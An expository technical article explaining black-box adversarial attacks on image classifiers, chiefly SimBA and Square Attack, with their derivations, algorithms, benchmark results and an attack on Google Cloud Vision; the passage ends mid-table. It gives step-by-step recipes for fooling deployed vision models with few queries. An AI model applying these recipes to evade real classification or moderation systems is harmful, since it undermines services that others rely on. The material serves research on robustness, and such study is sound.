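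In experiments, the formula worked well for subspaces. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested four networks, each on 1,000 random samples. With m = d/100, the predicted factor is 10, and the measured factor averaged 10.4 for both ImageNet networks, 10.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 11.0 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The boundary was almost straight in these slices except where the regions of several classes met.

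They also tried a subspace that was not fully random, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The input had about 228 times as many dimensions as this subspace. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network misclassify a picture as a pineapple.

### How small gains add up

The theorem shows that a random subspace contains a good direction, but an attacker without the gradient still has to find it. For a linear margin, choosing only the sign of each step is almost enough to do so.

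Suppose the attacker takes T random steps, all perpendicular to one another and each of length ε. (Here ε is the size of one step, and no longer the limit on the whole perturbation.) The attacker first tries adding a step. If the margin does not fall, they subtract the step instead. With T much smaller than d, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient has an average size of √(2/(πd)), ignoring its sign. With the right sign, each step therefore brings the picture closer to the boundary by ε√(2/(πd)) on average.
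2. After T steps, the picture is closer by Tε√(2/(πd)).
3. Because the steps are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, so the perturbation δ has length ε√T.
4. Dividing the progress by the length gives the cosine between the whole perturbation and the shortest path, √(2T/(πd)).
5. The picture reaches the boundary when the progress equals r*, which takes T = r*√(πd/2)/ε steps.

With d = 150,528, r* = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the attacker needs about 486 steps. Half of the steps succeed on the first query and half need a second, so the attack takes about 730 queries. The total perturbation has length 4.4, while a single step in a random direction would need a length of roughly 78.

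Even at the end of the search, the perturbation is a poor approximation of the gradient. The cosine between them is 0.045, so they are only 2.6° from perpendicular. But that cosine is nearly 18 times that of a typical random direction, and the attacker can move a distance of 4.4, which is enough to advance 0.2 along the gradient.

Many random steps succeed because the attacker uses feedback to choose the sign of each one. If the attacker took the same 486 steps but chose each sign by tossing a coin, the perturbation would be just as long but would be an ordinary burst of noise. Helpful and harmful steps would mostly cancel, leaving a typical movement of 0.011 towards the boundary or away from it. The chance of moving the full 0.2 would be about 1 in 10⁶⁹. With feedback, the steps all move towards the boundary, so the total movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the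 perturbation's length grows only as √T.

The attacker can also trade steps for length. Multiplying the number of steps by the squared length gives

T × ‖δ‖² = (π/2) × d × r*²

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The step size has dropped out. Halving ε to 0.1 doubles the number of steps to about 973 and reduces the length to 3.1. Doubling it to 0.4 reduces the number of steps to 243 and increases the length to 6.2. An attacker who wants a perturbation half as long needs four times as many steps.

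The best direction in a random subspace of 486 dimensions would reach the boundary at a length of 3.5. An attacker who chooses only the sign of each step produces a perturbation just 25% longer, approximately. The steps don't have to be exactly perpendicular, because independent random directions in 150,528 dimensions are so nearly perpendicular that the length would be almost the same.

In this idealised setting, however, random search is no better than estimating the gradient. An attacker could use 620 queries to measure the slope along 310 random directions, get an estimate with the same cosine of 0.045, and then take a single step of length 4.4. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) showed that such an estimate is close to the best possible when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. If random search does better on real networks, the reason must be something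 the linear calculation leaves out.

### Checking the distance to the boundary

All of these numbers depend on r*, and 0.2 was an assumption. Researchers estimate r* by running white-box attacks that look for the shortest successful perturbation. These estimates can be too large but not too small, since a better attack might find a shorter perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) compares seven such attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The median lengths ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, compared with 0.80 to 1.36 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training.

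*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports medians of 0.34 to 0.57 on ImageNet, but these are averages over three networks, two of which were adversarially trained. An r* of 0.2 is therefore the right order of magnitude for an ordinary network, though probably about twice as large as it should be for a typical picture. The table shows the results of the linear calculation for the lowest medians from *Revisiting DeepFool* and for the assumed value, with a step size of 0.2.

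| Network | r* | Steps | Queries | Length of perturbation | Length along one random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 219 | 330 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Assumed example | 0.20 | 486 | 730 | 4.4 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 0.80 | 1,945 | 2,920 | 8.8 | 310 |

Guo and colleagues used the same step size for SimBA on a ResNet-50 and measured an average length of 3.98 and a median of 944 queries. The calculation is therefore about right for the length but underestimates the number of queries.

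By these figures, a network can resist noise and still fall to random search. If the attacker is limited to an ℓ2 length of 5, a single burst of noise typically moves the picture only 5/√d = 0.013 towards the boundary or away from it. Within the same limit, a random search with steps of 0.2 can take 625 steps, using about 940 queries, and move the picture 0.26 towards the boundary. Pictures with an r* between these two values will usually survive the noise but not the search, and the median r* for an ordinary ResNet-50 is well inside that range. If r* were below 0.013, noise alone would often work. Sutton and colleagues likewise argue from theory that noise fails to reveal the weakness only because typical pictures are some distance from the boundary.

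Adversarial training moves r* above the range. To fool a network with an r* of 0.8 using a perturbation no longer than 5, the attacker would have to cut the step size to 0.064 and take about 6,050 steps. This would require about 9,080 queries, which is a lot but still feasible.

### How bad can a gradient estimate be?

An attacker needs a cosine of at least r* divided by the allowed length of the perturbation. If r* is 0.2 and the limit is 5, a cosine of 0.04 is enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate the gradient's signs must be for an attack on real networks to work. They used the fast gradient sign method to change every number in 1,000 random ImageNet pictures by 0.05, but kept the correct sign for only a randomly chosen part of the numbers and gave the rest random signs.

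When 20% of the signs were set correctly and the rest were random, a single step still fooled the network on more than 60% of the pictures. (Random signs are right half the time, so about 60% of all the signs were correct.) The random signs had almost no overall effect on the margin, and the other fifth were enough to fool the network on those pictures.

The experiment is good evidence that crude estimates can work, but its perturbations were much longer than those of the random search described above, with an ℓ2 length of about 19.4 for a 224 × 224 picture. If the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve, a step with 20% of the signs set correctly should bring the picture about 3.1 closer to a flat boundary, which is many times the usual r*. If the margin were linear, nearly every picture would have crossed the boundary. The actual success rate was lower, which suggests that the gradient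 changes substantially over such a distance.

The gradient changes less over shorter distances. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the true gradients at successive points along the path of a gradient-estimating attack and found a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradients were still correlated when each step had an ℓ2 length of 4, close to the total length of the perturbation in the 486-step example.

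### Where the linear model breaks down

Curvature is the most obvious problem. If the boundary bends away from the picture with radius R, it is about L²/(2R) farther away once the attacker has moved a distance L sideways. In the 486-step example, where L is 4.4, a radius of 100 would add about half of r* to the distance the attacker has to cover. The boundary could equally bend towards the picture and make the attack easier.

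Real networks probably violate the subspace theorem's curvature condition, which applies to the most sharply bent direction at the worst point. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, *Revisiting DeepFool* reports that the largest curvature of the score at the input, divided by the length of the gradient, averaged 74. Surfaces of equal score can therefore bend with a radius as small as 1/74, or 0.014. But a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the most curved direction too, so average curvature matters more for random steps. Earlier studies found that average curvature is small near real pictures, which would explain why the √(d/m) formula fits so well despite its strict condition.

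The flat model is much less accurate for single bursts of noise. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the boundary is flat and at distance r*, a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius D crosses it with probability at most

½ × (1 − r*²/D²)^(d/2)

They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where d is 3,072. When D is ten times the adversarial length, the formula gives at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations works. In the experiment, at least one worked for 41% of the susceptible test pictures. Either the boundaries bent towards the pictures or the gradient-based attack had overestimated r*. An overestimate of about 60% would explain the result, and the attacks compared in *Revisiting DeepFool* differed by more than that.

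Curvature can also make individual steps fail. The gain from following the gradient is proportional to ε, while the effect of curvature is proportional to ε². When a step is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient, curvature can outweigh the gain, so neither adding nor subtracting the step lowers the score. Guo and colleagues found that for a ResNet-50, 73% of random changes to a single colour value lowered the probability of the correct class when either added or subtracted. For a linear score, the figure would be essentially 100%. The attacker uses two queries on each of the remaining 27% and makes no progress.

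Changing one colour value at a time isn't a random direction in the sense used in the calculation either. If the gradient were concentrated in a few pixels, most of these steps would achieve almost nothing. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry examined the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet pictures and found no such concentration, whether they divided the pictures into individual pixels or broke them up in two other standard ways.

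When the attacker sees probabilities, saturation is a problem if the service returns too few digits. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 10 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. Each of the 486 steps lowers the lead by about 0.02 on average, but the softmax function is so flat at this point that the probability falls by only about one millionth. Random search uses only whether the score fell, so even this small drop is enough if the service returns enough digits to show it. If the service rounds to three decimal places, the attacker gets no guidance from the first steps.

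Every number in a picture must stay between 0 and 1. A white pixel cannot become brighter, so part of a step may be lost, and the attacker may have to use the less helpful sign. Ordinary image files also store only 256 brightness levels. A step of length 0.2 spread evenly over 150,528 numbers changes each by about an eighth of a level, so rounding to whole levels would erase the first step. The same step applied to a single colour value changes it by 51 levels, so rounding would not erase it.

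## How does SimBA turn random orthogonal steps into an attack?

SimBA is a practical version of the search for signs. The attacker fixes a set of perpendicular directions beforehand and tries them in random order, whereas the idealised search takes each step in a completely random direction.

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a picture x, its correct label y, a step size ε and a set Q of directions. Q is an orthonormal basis or part of one, so every direction in it has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. The procedure of Guo and colleagues then goes like this:

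1. Set the perturbation δ to zero. Query x and note the probability p of the correct class.
2. If the predicted label is no longer y, stop and return δ.
3. Draw a random direction q from Q that has not come up before.
4. Query x + δ + εq. If the probability of y is now below p, add εq to δ, replace p with the new value and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, query x + δ − εq. If the probability of y is below p, subtract εq from δ, replace p and go back to step 2.
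6. If neither sign lowered the probability, leave δ alone and go back to step 2.

The attacker saves queries by keeping the first sign that works, without checking whether the other would have worked better. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction, close to the linear model's 1.5. The query that tests a step also gives the value of p for the next comparison, so the attacker doesn't need to measure the current picture again.

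SimBA checks the label only after keeping a step, so it could discard a successful adversarial example. With three or more classes, a trial step could raise the probability of the correct class but raise another class's probability even more, changing the predicted label. SimBA would reject this step because the correct class became more probable. This should be rare.

Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. In the pixel version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, so a 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 directions, and each step raises or lowers one value by ε. In the low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, each direction is a smooth wave pattern across the whole picture, taken from the discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG compression). Smooth patterns tend to lower the score more per step.

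"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" suggests that any orthonormal basis would work, but a basis of truly random directions is impractical. The attacker has to store all the earlier directions to make each new one perpendicular to them. At four bytes per number, 10,000 directions for a 224 × 224 picture take about 6 gigabytes. For a pixel direction, the attacker only has to store the pixel's position, and a wave pattern can be computed from its frequency. The whole attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

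### Why the directions are perpendicular and never reused

If the attacker could draw the same direction twice, a second step with the opposite sign would cancel the first and waste the queries used for both. A second step with the same sign would bring the combined length to 2ε, whereas two perpendicular steps have a combined length of only about 1.41ε. Directions that partly overlap would cause the same problems to a lesser degree.

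Because the directions are perpendicular, the attacker also knows in advance how long the perturbation can get. After trying T directions,

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T

where each α is ε, −ε or, if neither sign helped, 0. The squared length of δ is its dot product with itself, which is the sum of α_i α_j (q_i · q_j) over all pairs i and j. For two different directions, q_i · q_j is 0 because they are perpendicular. For a direction paired with itself, it is 1 because the direction has length one. That leaves

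‖δ‖² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ T × ε²

and therefore ‖δ‖ ≤ √T × ε. The two sides are equal if every direction produced a step. If the attacker clips the picture so that all its numbers stay between 0 and 1, the bound still holds, since clipping only moves each number back towards its original value.

The proof doesn't depend on the classifier, so the bound holds for any network. The bound doesn't guarantee that the steps will reach a decision boundary.

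### An example in four dimensions

Take a "picture" of four numbers, none of them near 0 or 1, and a classifier with two classes whose margin is exactly linear:

margin = 0.55 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ + 0.1δ₄

With two classes, the probability of the correct class falls exactly when the margin falls, so we only need to track the margin. The step size is 0.2, and the attack randomly picks the coordinates in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. After the initial query, the attack runs as follows.

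| Trial query | Coordinate | Change tried | Margin at the trial point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.2 | 0.65 | rejected |
| 2 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | kept |
| 3 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.85 | rejected |
| 4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.05 | kept |
| 5 | 4 | +0.2 | 0.07 | rejected |
| 6 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.03 | kept |
| 7 | 2 | +0.2 | −0.17 | kept, and the label changes |

The final perturbation is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). Its length is √4 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is exactly the bound. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.55 / √(2² + 1² + 0.5² + 0.1²), or about 0.24, so SimBA's is about two thirds longer.

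Most of the waste comes from coordinates 3 and 4, which took four of the seven trial queries and together lowered the margin by only 0.12. If coordinates 1 and 2 had been drawn first, the attack would have needed three trial queries and ended at a length of 0.28. The pixel version draws its coordinates with equal probability, regardless of how much each one affects the network's output.

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) addresses this with a variant called SimBA+. The attacker computes the gradient of a substitute network they can access, and samples coordinates with larger gradients more often. SimBA+ is less simple than SimBA because the attacker needs a second network that is sensitive to the same parts of a picture as the target.

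The step size can also be too small. In the example, an attacker using ε = 0.1 could lower the margin by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.36, and would run out of directions before reaching the boundary. Running out is hardly a concern with 150,528 directions, but it can be with a short list of low-frequency patterns, so Guo and colleagues started SimBA-DCT with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added another 1/32 whenever those ran out.

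### The ImageNet test

Guo and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and attacked each with ε = 0.2, trying at most 10,000 directions. The table gives their average results for untargeted attacks, alongside those of earlier attacks. The Boundary attack, Opt-attack and LFBA use only the classifier's predicted labels. QL, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, estimates gradients. Bandits-TD, from *Prior Convictions*, does too, but reuses information from earlier steps and from neighbouring pixels.

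| Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | Average ℓ2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | label only | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | label only | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| LFBA | label only | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA (pixels) | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
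| SimBA-DCT | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

(The running text of the paper gives 1,232 queries for SimBA-DCT instead of 1,283.)

The label-only attacks got less information from each query, so Bandits-TD is the better comparison. On average, SimBA needed about a third as many queries as Bandits-TD, and SimBA-DCT about a quarter. Both also succeeded more often and with shorter perturbations. The medians were lower than the averages, at 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT, and one picture took only 36.

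But the attacks may not have had the same limit on length. Bandits-TD's average length of exactly 5.00 suggests that it was capped at 5 and reached the cap every time. SimBA's only limit was the 10,000 directions, which would allow a length of up to 20. If SimBA needed a length of 7 to fool the classifier on a difficult picture, that would count as a success, while Bandits-TD would have failed on the same picture because of its cap. A cap of 5 may also partly explain why SimBA-DCT failed so often in Andriushchenko and colleagues' later test on Inception v3. But Inception v3 is also harder to fool than ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues found that some pictures took more than 10,000 queries on Inception v3, while on DenseNet-121 the pixel version of SimBA had succeeded on nearly every picture after 6,000.

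The pixel version's average perturbation length of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 full steps of 0.2. The attacker therefore changes about 400 of the picture's 150,528 numbers, each by 51 of the 256 brightness levels. This produces scattered, sharply altered dots covering less than 1% of the pixels. Guo and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible. Its ℓ2 norm is small, but its ℓ∞ norm is 0.2, four times the usual ImageNet limit of 0.05, so it would not qualify in an evaluation that used the ℓ∞ norm.

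SimBA-DCT is quicker on most pictures but eventually falls behind the pixel version in success rate, because for some pictures no low-frequency perturbation seems to work. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the range of frequencies separately for each picture and leave this to future work.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. The service returns scores only for the main concepts it detects in a picture, so the attacker can't always look up the score of the correct class. They therefore tried to remove the three concepts the service had originally ranked highest, by lowering the highest probability it still gave to any of the three. The rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

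On 50 random pictures, SimBA succeeded on about 70% within 5,000 calls. LFBA, the only other attack the researchers could afford to test, succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls. They counted an LFBA attack as successful only if its perturbation was no longer than the longest one from a successful SimBA attack. At $1.50 per thousand calls, 5,000 calls cost $7.50, while some other attacks might have cost $150 per picture.

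Removing three concepts is a looser goal than causing a wrong label, because concepts overlap and a picture can lose its top three and still have a reasonable description. In Guo and colleagues' example, the service first listed "camera accessory", "product" and "hardware" for a photograph of camera equipment. After the attack, "weapon" and "gun" led the list at 94% each, which is plainly wrong. But the attack strengthened an existing mistake, since the service had already listed "gun" at 61% for the untouched photograph. It also still listed "optical instrument" at 59% after the attack.

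The result describes the service as it was in 2019. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record a new default model for labelling pictures in December 2020. In August 2024 Google Cloud announced another, which was to become the default after 90 days. The 70% figure can't be assumed to hold for either model.

Attacks on a real service also face obstacles that are missing when researchers run the network on their own computer. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, point out that earlier tests often added the perturbation after shrinking the picture to the network's input size, and skipped the lossy JPEG compression that pictures often undergo before reaching a service. Both choices make the attack easier. If a service shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, a change of 0.2 to one pixel becomes 0.0125, or about three brightness levels. Wu and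 colleagues report much lower success rates against cloud services than against local networks.

Time is another obstacle. They put a typical response at 0.5 to 2 seconds, so 5,000 calls made one after another take between 40 minutes and nearly three hours. SimBA seems hard to speed up because each step starts from the result of the one before. Wu and colleagues avoid this by sending a batch of directions at once, with both signs of each, and then adding all the steps that helped. This assumes that steps that help separately also help together, as they would if the margin were linear. Sending many queries at once made their attacks about five times faster.

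### Where the method falls short

SimBA needs continuous scores. If the service returns only a label, nearly every trial gets the same answer, and the algorithm rejects both signs.

SimBA gets its length bound by trying each direction only once, so the attacker also can't undo a step. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so a pixel that needed darkening early in the attack might later need brightening, but its direction is used up. The attacker can't retry a rejected direction either, or go further in one that turned out to be especially good. In the four-dimensional example, lowering the first number by 0.28 would have been enough to cross the boundary without touching the other three. SimBA allows only a single step of 0.2 there and has to make up the difference by changing other numbers.

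As in the linear model, a smaller ε makes the perturbation shorter but the attack slower. Guo and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class falls almost in proportion to ε on average, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular value. They used 0.2 throughout and suggested that adapting the step size during the attack could work better.

A less obvious weakness is that SimBA minimises only the probability of the correct class, while the attacker wants the margin below zero. If that probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the margin falls by 0.20 when the runner-up gains all of the difference, but by only about 0.10 when the gain is spread over hundreds of other classes.

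Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this "class drift" and tested a remedy. After a few steps, the attacker picks the most probable wrong class, then keeps only the steps that raise its probability. In tests of the low-frequency version on 100 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and up to 10,000 directions, this raised the success rate on a ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. Committing to a random wrong class instead lowered it to 14%.

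The gain was much smaller on the other four ordinary networks, between one and six percentage points. It disappeared on two adversarially trained networks, where SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of the pictures with or without the fix. The fix takes only one query, because with SimBA the class that the attacker settled on was always the runner-up for the untouched picture. Minimising the margin should have much the same effect, since the margin always includes the strongest rival class. Tariolle and Yger confirmed this for Square Attack, which did no better by committing to a class when it already used the margin.

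### SimBA in 2026

Researchers still use SimBA, but mostly as a baseline for comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) compared it with their new attack, RIBA, in which a small network learns from each query which perturbations to try next. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and set an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Their query counts cover only successful attacks.

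| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

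SimBA came last on every target, behind Square Attack among others. Without any redesign, it still fooled ViT-B/16 on four out of five images, even though ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a design that was adopted for image classification after SimBA appeared.

SimBA is poorly suited to an ℓ∞ limit, though. The pixel version can change each pixel value only once, and a limit of 0.05 caps that change at 0.05, whereas Guo and colleagues used steps of 0.2. It therefore needs about four times as many steps to cover the same distance to the boundary. This explains part of SimBA's poor performance in comparisons that use an ℓ∞ limit.

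*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies users who pool their queries to find perturbations that correct a platform's harmful decisions. It compares them with users who each work alone using SimBA. Because a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, the paper also compares them with lone users of Square Attack, and the advantage of pooling shrinks.

Researchers also use SimBA to build other attacks and to test defenses. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts SimBA and five other attacks to work inside a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in stages. The attacker applies SimBA's rule to the model's compressed representation of the picture instead of to the pixels, and the final pixels may change by any amount as long as the picture looks natural. *Enhancing Stateful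 Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) uses SimBA's queries to test a system that tries to detect attacks in progress. Javeri and colleagues designed their altered scores partly to make attackers who follow this kind of rule keep the wrong steps.

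## Which random changes work best, and why?

A completely random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and a black-box attacker can't see the gradient to choose a better one. But the gradients of image classifiers share features, so an attacker who draws directions that align better with most gradients can lower the margin more at each step and use fewer queries.

The linear model gives the size of the gain. Suppose the attacker draws directions only from a subspace of m dimensions, and this subspace holds a share s of the gradient's squared length. On average, each step then lowers the margin by

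√(s × d/m)

times as much as a step in a completely random direction. A random subspace holds a share of about m/d, so the factor is 1 and the attacker gains nothing. To gain, the attacker needs a subspace that holds more than its fair share of the gradient.

### Smooth waves

The low-frequency version of SimBA uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. In one colour channel of w × w pixels, the wave with frequencies a and b has the value

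cos(π(i + ½)a / w) × cos(π(j + ½)b / w)

at row i and column j, multiplied by a constant that gives the wave a length of one. All four numbers run from 0 to w − 1. If a and b are both 0, the pattern is uniform. If a is 1, it fades once from top to bottom, and if a is close to w, it changes sign at almost every row. The waves are all perpendicular to one another, so they form an orthonormal basis, as SimBA requires.

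To make a smooth perturbation, the attacker uses only waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both below some fraction r of the image width w. For a 224 × 224 image with r = 1/8, that leaves 28 × 28 waves per colour, or 2,352 across the three colours, 1/64 of the full number.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) reasoned that most of the information that identifies an object lies in the low frequencies (JPEG compression relies on this), so networks probably learn to respond to them most strongly. They added single noise vectors of equal length to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested them on a ResNet-50. Noise with r of about 1/8 fooled the network most often, and noise that used all frequencies fooled it least often.

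They also ran a white-box attack restricted to low frequencies. The table gives the length of its perturbations relative to those of the unrestricted attack, calculated from the average mean squared errors. The last column gives the ratio that theory predicts for a random subspace of the same size, √(d/m).

| Frequencies allowed | Dimensions | Success rate | Relative length | Prediction for a random subspace |
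|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

With r = 1/8, the attacker gives up 98% of the dimensions but needs a perturbation only 1.6 times as long. If the margin were linear, this would mean that the low frequencies hold about 40% of the gradient's squared length, and that each low-frequency step changes the margin about as much as five completely random ones.

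SimBA's actual gain was smaller, about a factor of 1.7. Judging by the average lengths of its perturbations, it took about 400 full steps with pixels and 230 with waves. The 40% is probably too high, because a white-box attacker recomputes the gradient after every step and can find low-frequency routes that the first gradient doesn't point to.

Low-frequency waves also waste fewer queries. Guo and colleagues found that 98% of the low-frequency directions lowered the probability of the correct class when either added to or subtracted from the image, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The slope is steeper along the waves, so curvature less often cancels the gain from a step.

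### What the restriction costs

For some pictures, no small change made only of smooth waves will fool the classifier. The white-box attack failed on 44% of pictures when it could use only the lowest 1/32 of frequencies, even though it had the exact gradient, so a black-box attacker with the same restriction is unlikely to succeed on those pictures by sending more queries. In a harder test, where SimBA had to produce a particular wrong label, the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every picture.

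Using low-frequency changes helps less on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, where pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, both versions of SimBA took about 300 queries on average, with the low-frequency version needing slightly more.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested low-frequency perturbations using gradient-based attacks. Restricting the attack to low frequencies helped mainly against networks with defences, and made it weaker against NASNet, an ordinary network. They concluded that low-frequency perturbations are not generally more effective, and that they exploit weaknesses in the defences of the time. This doesn't contradict the results for SimBA, which has no access to the gradient and so saves queries by searching a smaller space. An attacker who has the gradient doesn't need a smaller space to search, so the restriction can only remove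 options.

### Square Attack, step by step

Square Attack draws a different kind of change: a square patch of one colour. Its ℓ∞ version takes a picture x and a limit ε, usually 0.05 for ImageNet, and Andriushchenko and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, and separately for red, green and blue, choose at random whether to raise or lower the original values by ε. Query the result and note the margin.
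2. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
3. Choose a random position for a square of h × h pixels.
4. For each of the three colour channels, pick a random sign. Set every value of that channel inside the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε, according to the sign.
5. Clip all values to between 0 and 1, and query the new picture.
6. If the margin has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise, restore the previous picture.
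7. Stop when the margin is below zero or the queries run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture, so they are 50 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 picture. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, which reduces the width to 3 pixels. The large squares make coarse corrections early on, and the small ones refine them. The starting area is the attack's only setting, and the average number of queries on a ResNet-50 stayed below 140 for every value tested between 1.25% and 40%.

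SimBA starts with no perturbation and adds to it, whereas Square Attack uses the full allowed change from the first query. Except where values are clipped at 0 or 1, every number in the image always differs from the original by exactly ε. For a linear margin, the best perturbation has this form, so the attacker only has to find the right signs. At first the signs are random and their effects mostly cancel out. Each accepted square then reduces the margin a little more. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attacker can correct mistakes, which SimBA doesn't allow.

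Using the full change everywhere can make it visible, as Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge for perturbations with a limit of 0.05. They repeated the test with a limit of 4/255, less than a third as large, and found those perturbations imperceptible. On a ResNet-50, the attack still failed on only 0.3% of pictures, but the average number of queries rose from 73 to 652. On Inception v3, it failed on 5.4%.

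### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 limit, a strong change in one place has to come at the expense of another.

The attack begins with a 5 × 5 grid of tiles and scales the whole perturbation to the allowed length. In each round it picks two random square windows. It erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed length to strengthen the other, where it adds a new pattern with two neighbouring peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. If clipping has left the perturbation shorter than allowed, the attack uses the remaining length too. The perturbation therefore has exactly the allowed length before each clipping.

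### Why squares of one colour?

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the shape by the way convolutional networks process a picture. The first layer slides small filters across it. A filter of s × s pixels computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, at every position. If the attacker changes only some of the pixels, a filter's output can change the most where all the pixels beneath it have changed. The attacker should therefore arrange the changed pixels so that the filter fits inside them in as many positions as possible. For a rectangle of a × b pixels, the number of positions is

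(a − s + 1) × (b − s + 1)

A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle in 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle in 10. It doesn't fit inside a 2 × 18 strip, although all four shapes contain 36 pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape closest to it always fits the filter in the most positions.

The argument covers only the largest possible change in the first layer. To reach that maximum, each pixel's change would need the same sign as the filter weight it is multiplied by, and a square of one colour doesn't meet this condition. If a filter's weights add up to zero, such as an edge detector's, its output doesn't change at all inside the square.

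Using one colour for the whole square helps because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. Suppose the gradient is g at every pixel of an h × h square. If the attacker shifts all the pixels in the same direction, the effects add up to a total proportional to h² × g. If each pixel gets its own random sign, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically proportional to h × g. For a 50 × 50 square, the first total is typically about 50 times larger. Smooth waves also help because they move neighbouring pixels together.

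This explanation fits the initial stripes less well, because neighbouring columns often have opposite signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes because they had observed that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them.

### What the convergence result proves

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a form of random search converges. If the function is smooth and the step size suits the number of steps T, the smallest expected length of the gradient along the path is at most a constant divided by √T, so with enough steps the search reaches a point where the function is almost flat.

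This doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, since the margin may be flat where it is still positive. The proof also assumes that the perturbation has no limit and that the random changes have some overlap, on average, with every direction. Squares of one colour fail the second condition. If the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard, its effects cancel exactly over any 2 × 2 square, so no square of that size makes progress. The proof does cover a variant that gives every number in the square its own random sign, but that variant is slower in practice.

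### Which parts of the design matter

To separate the effects of the design choices, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different versions of the ℓ∞ attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Every version fooled the network on all the pictures within 10,000 queries, so the averages cover the same pictures.

| Pixels changed in each step | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
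|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | one per number | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
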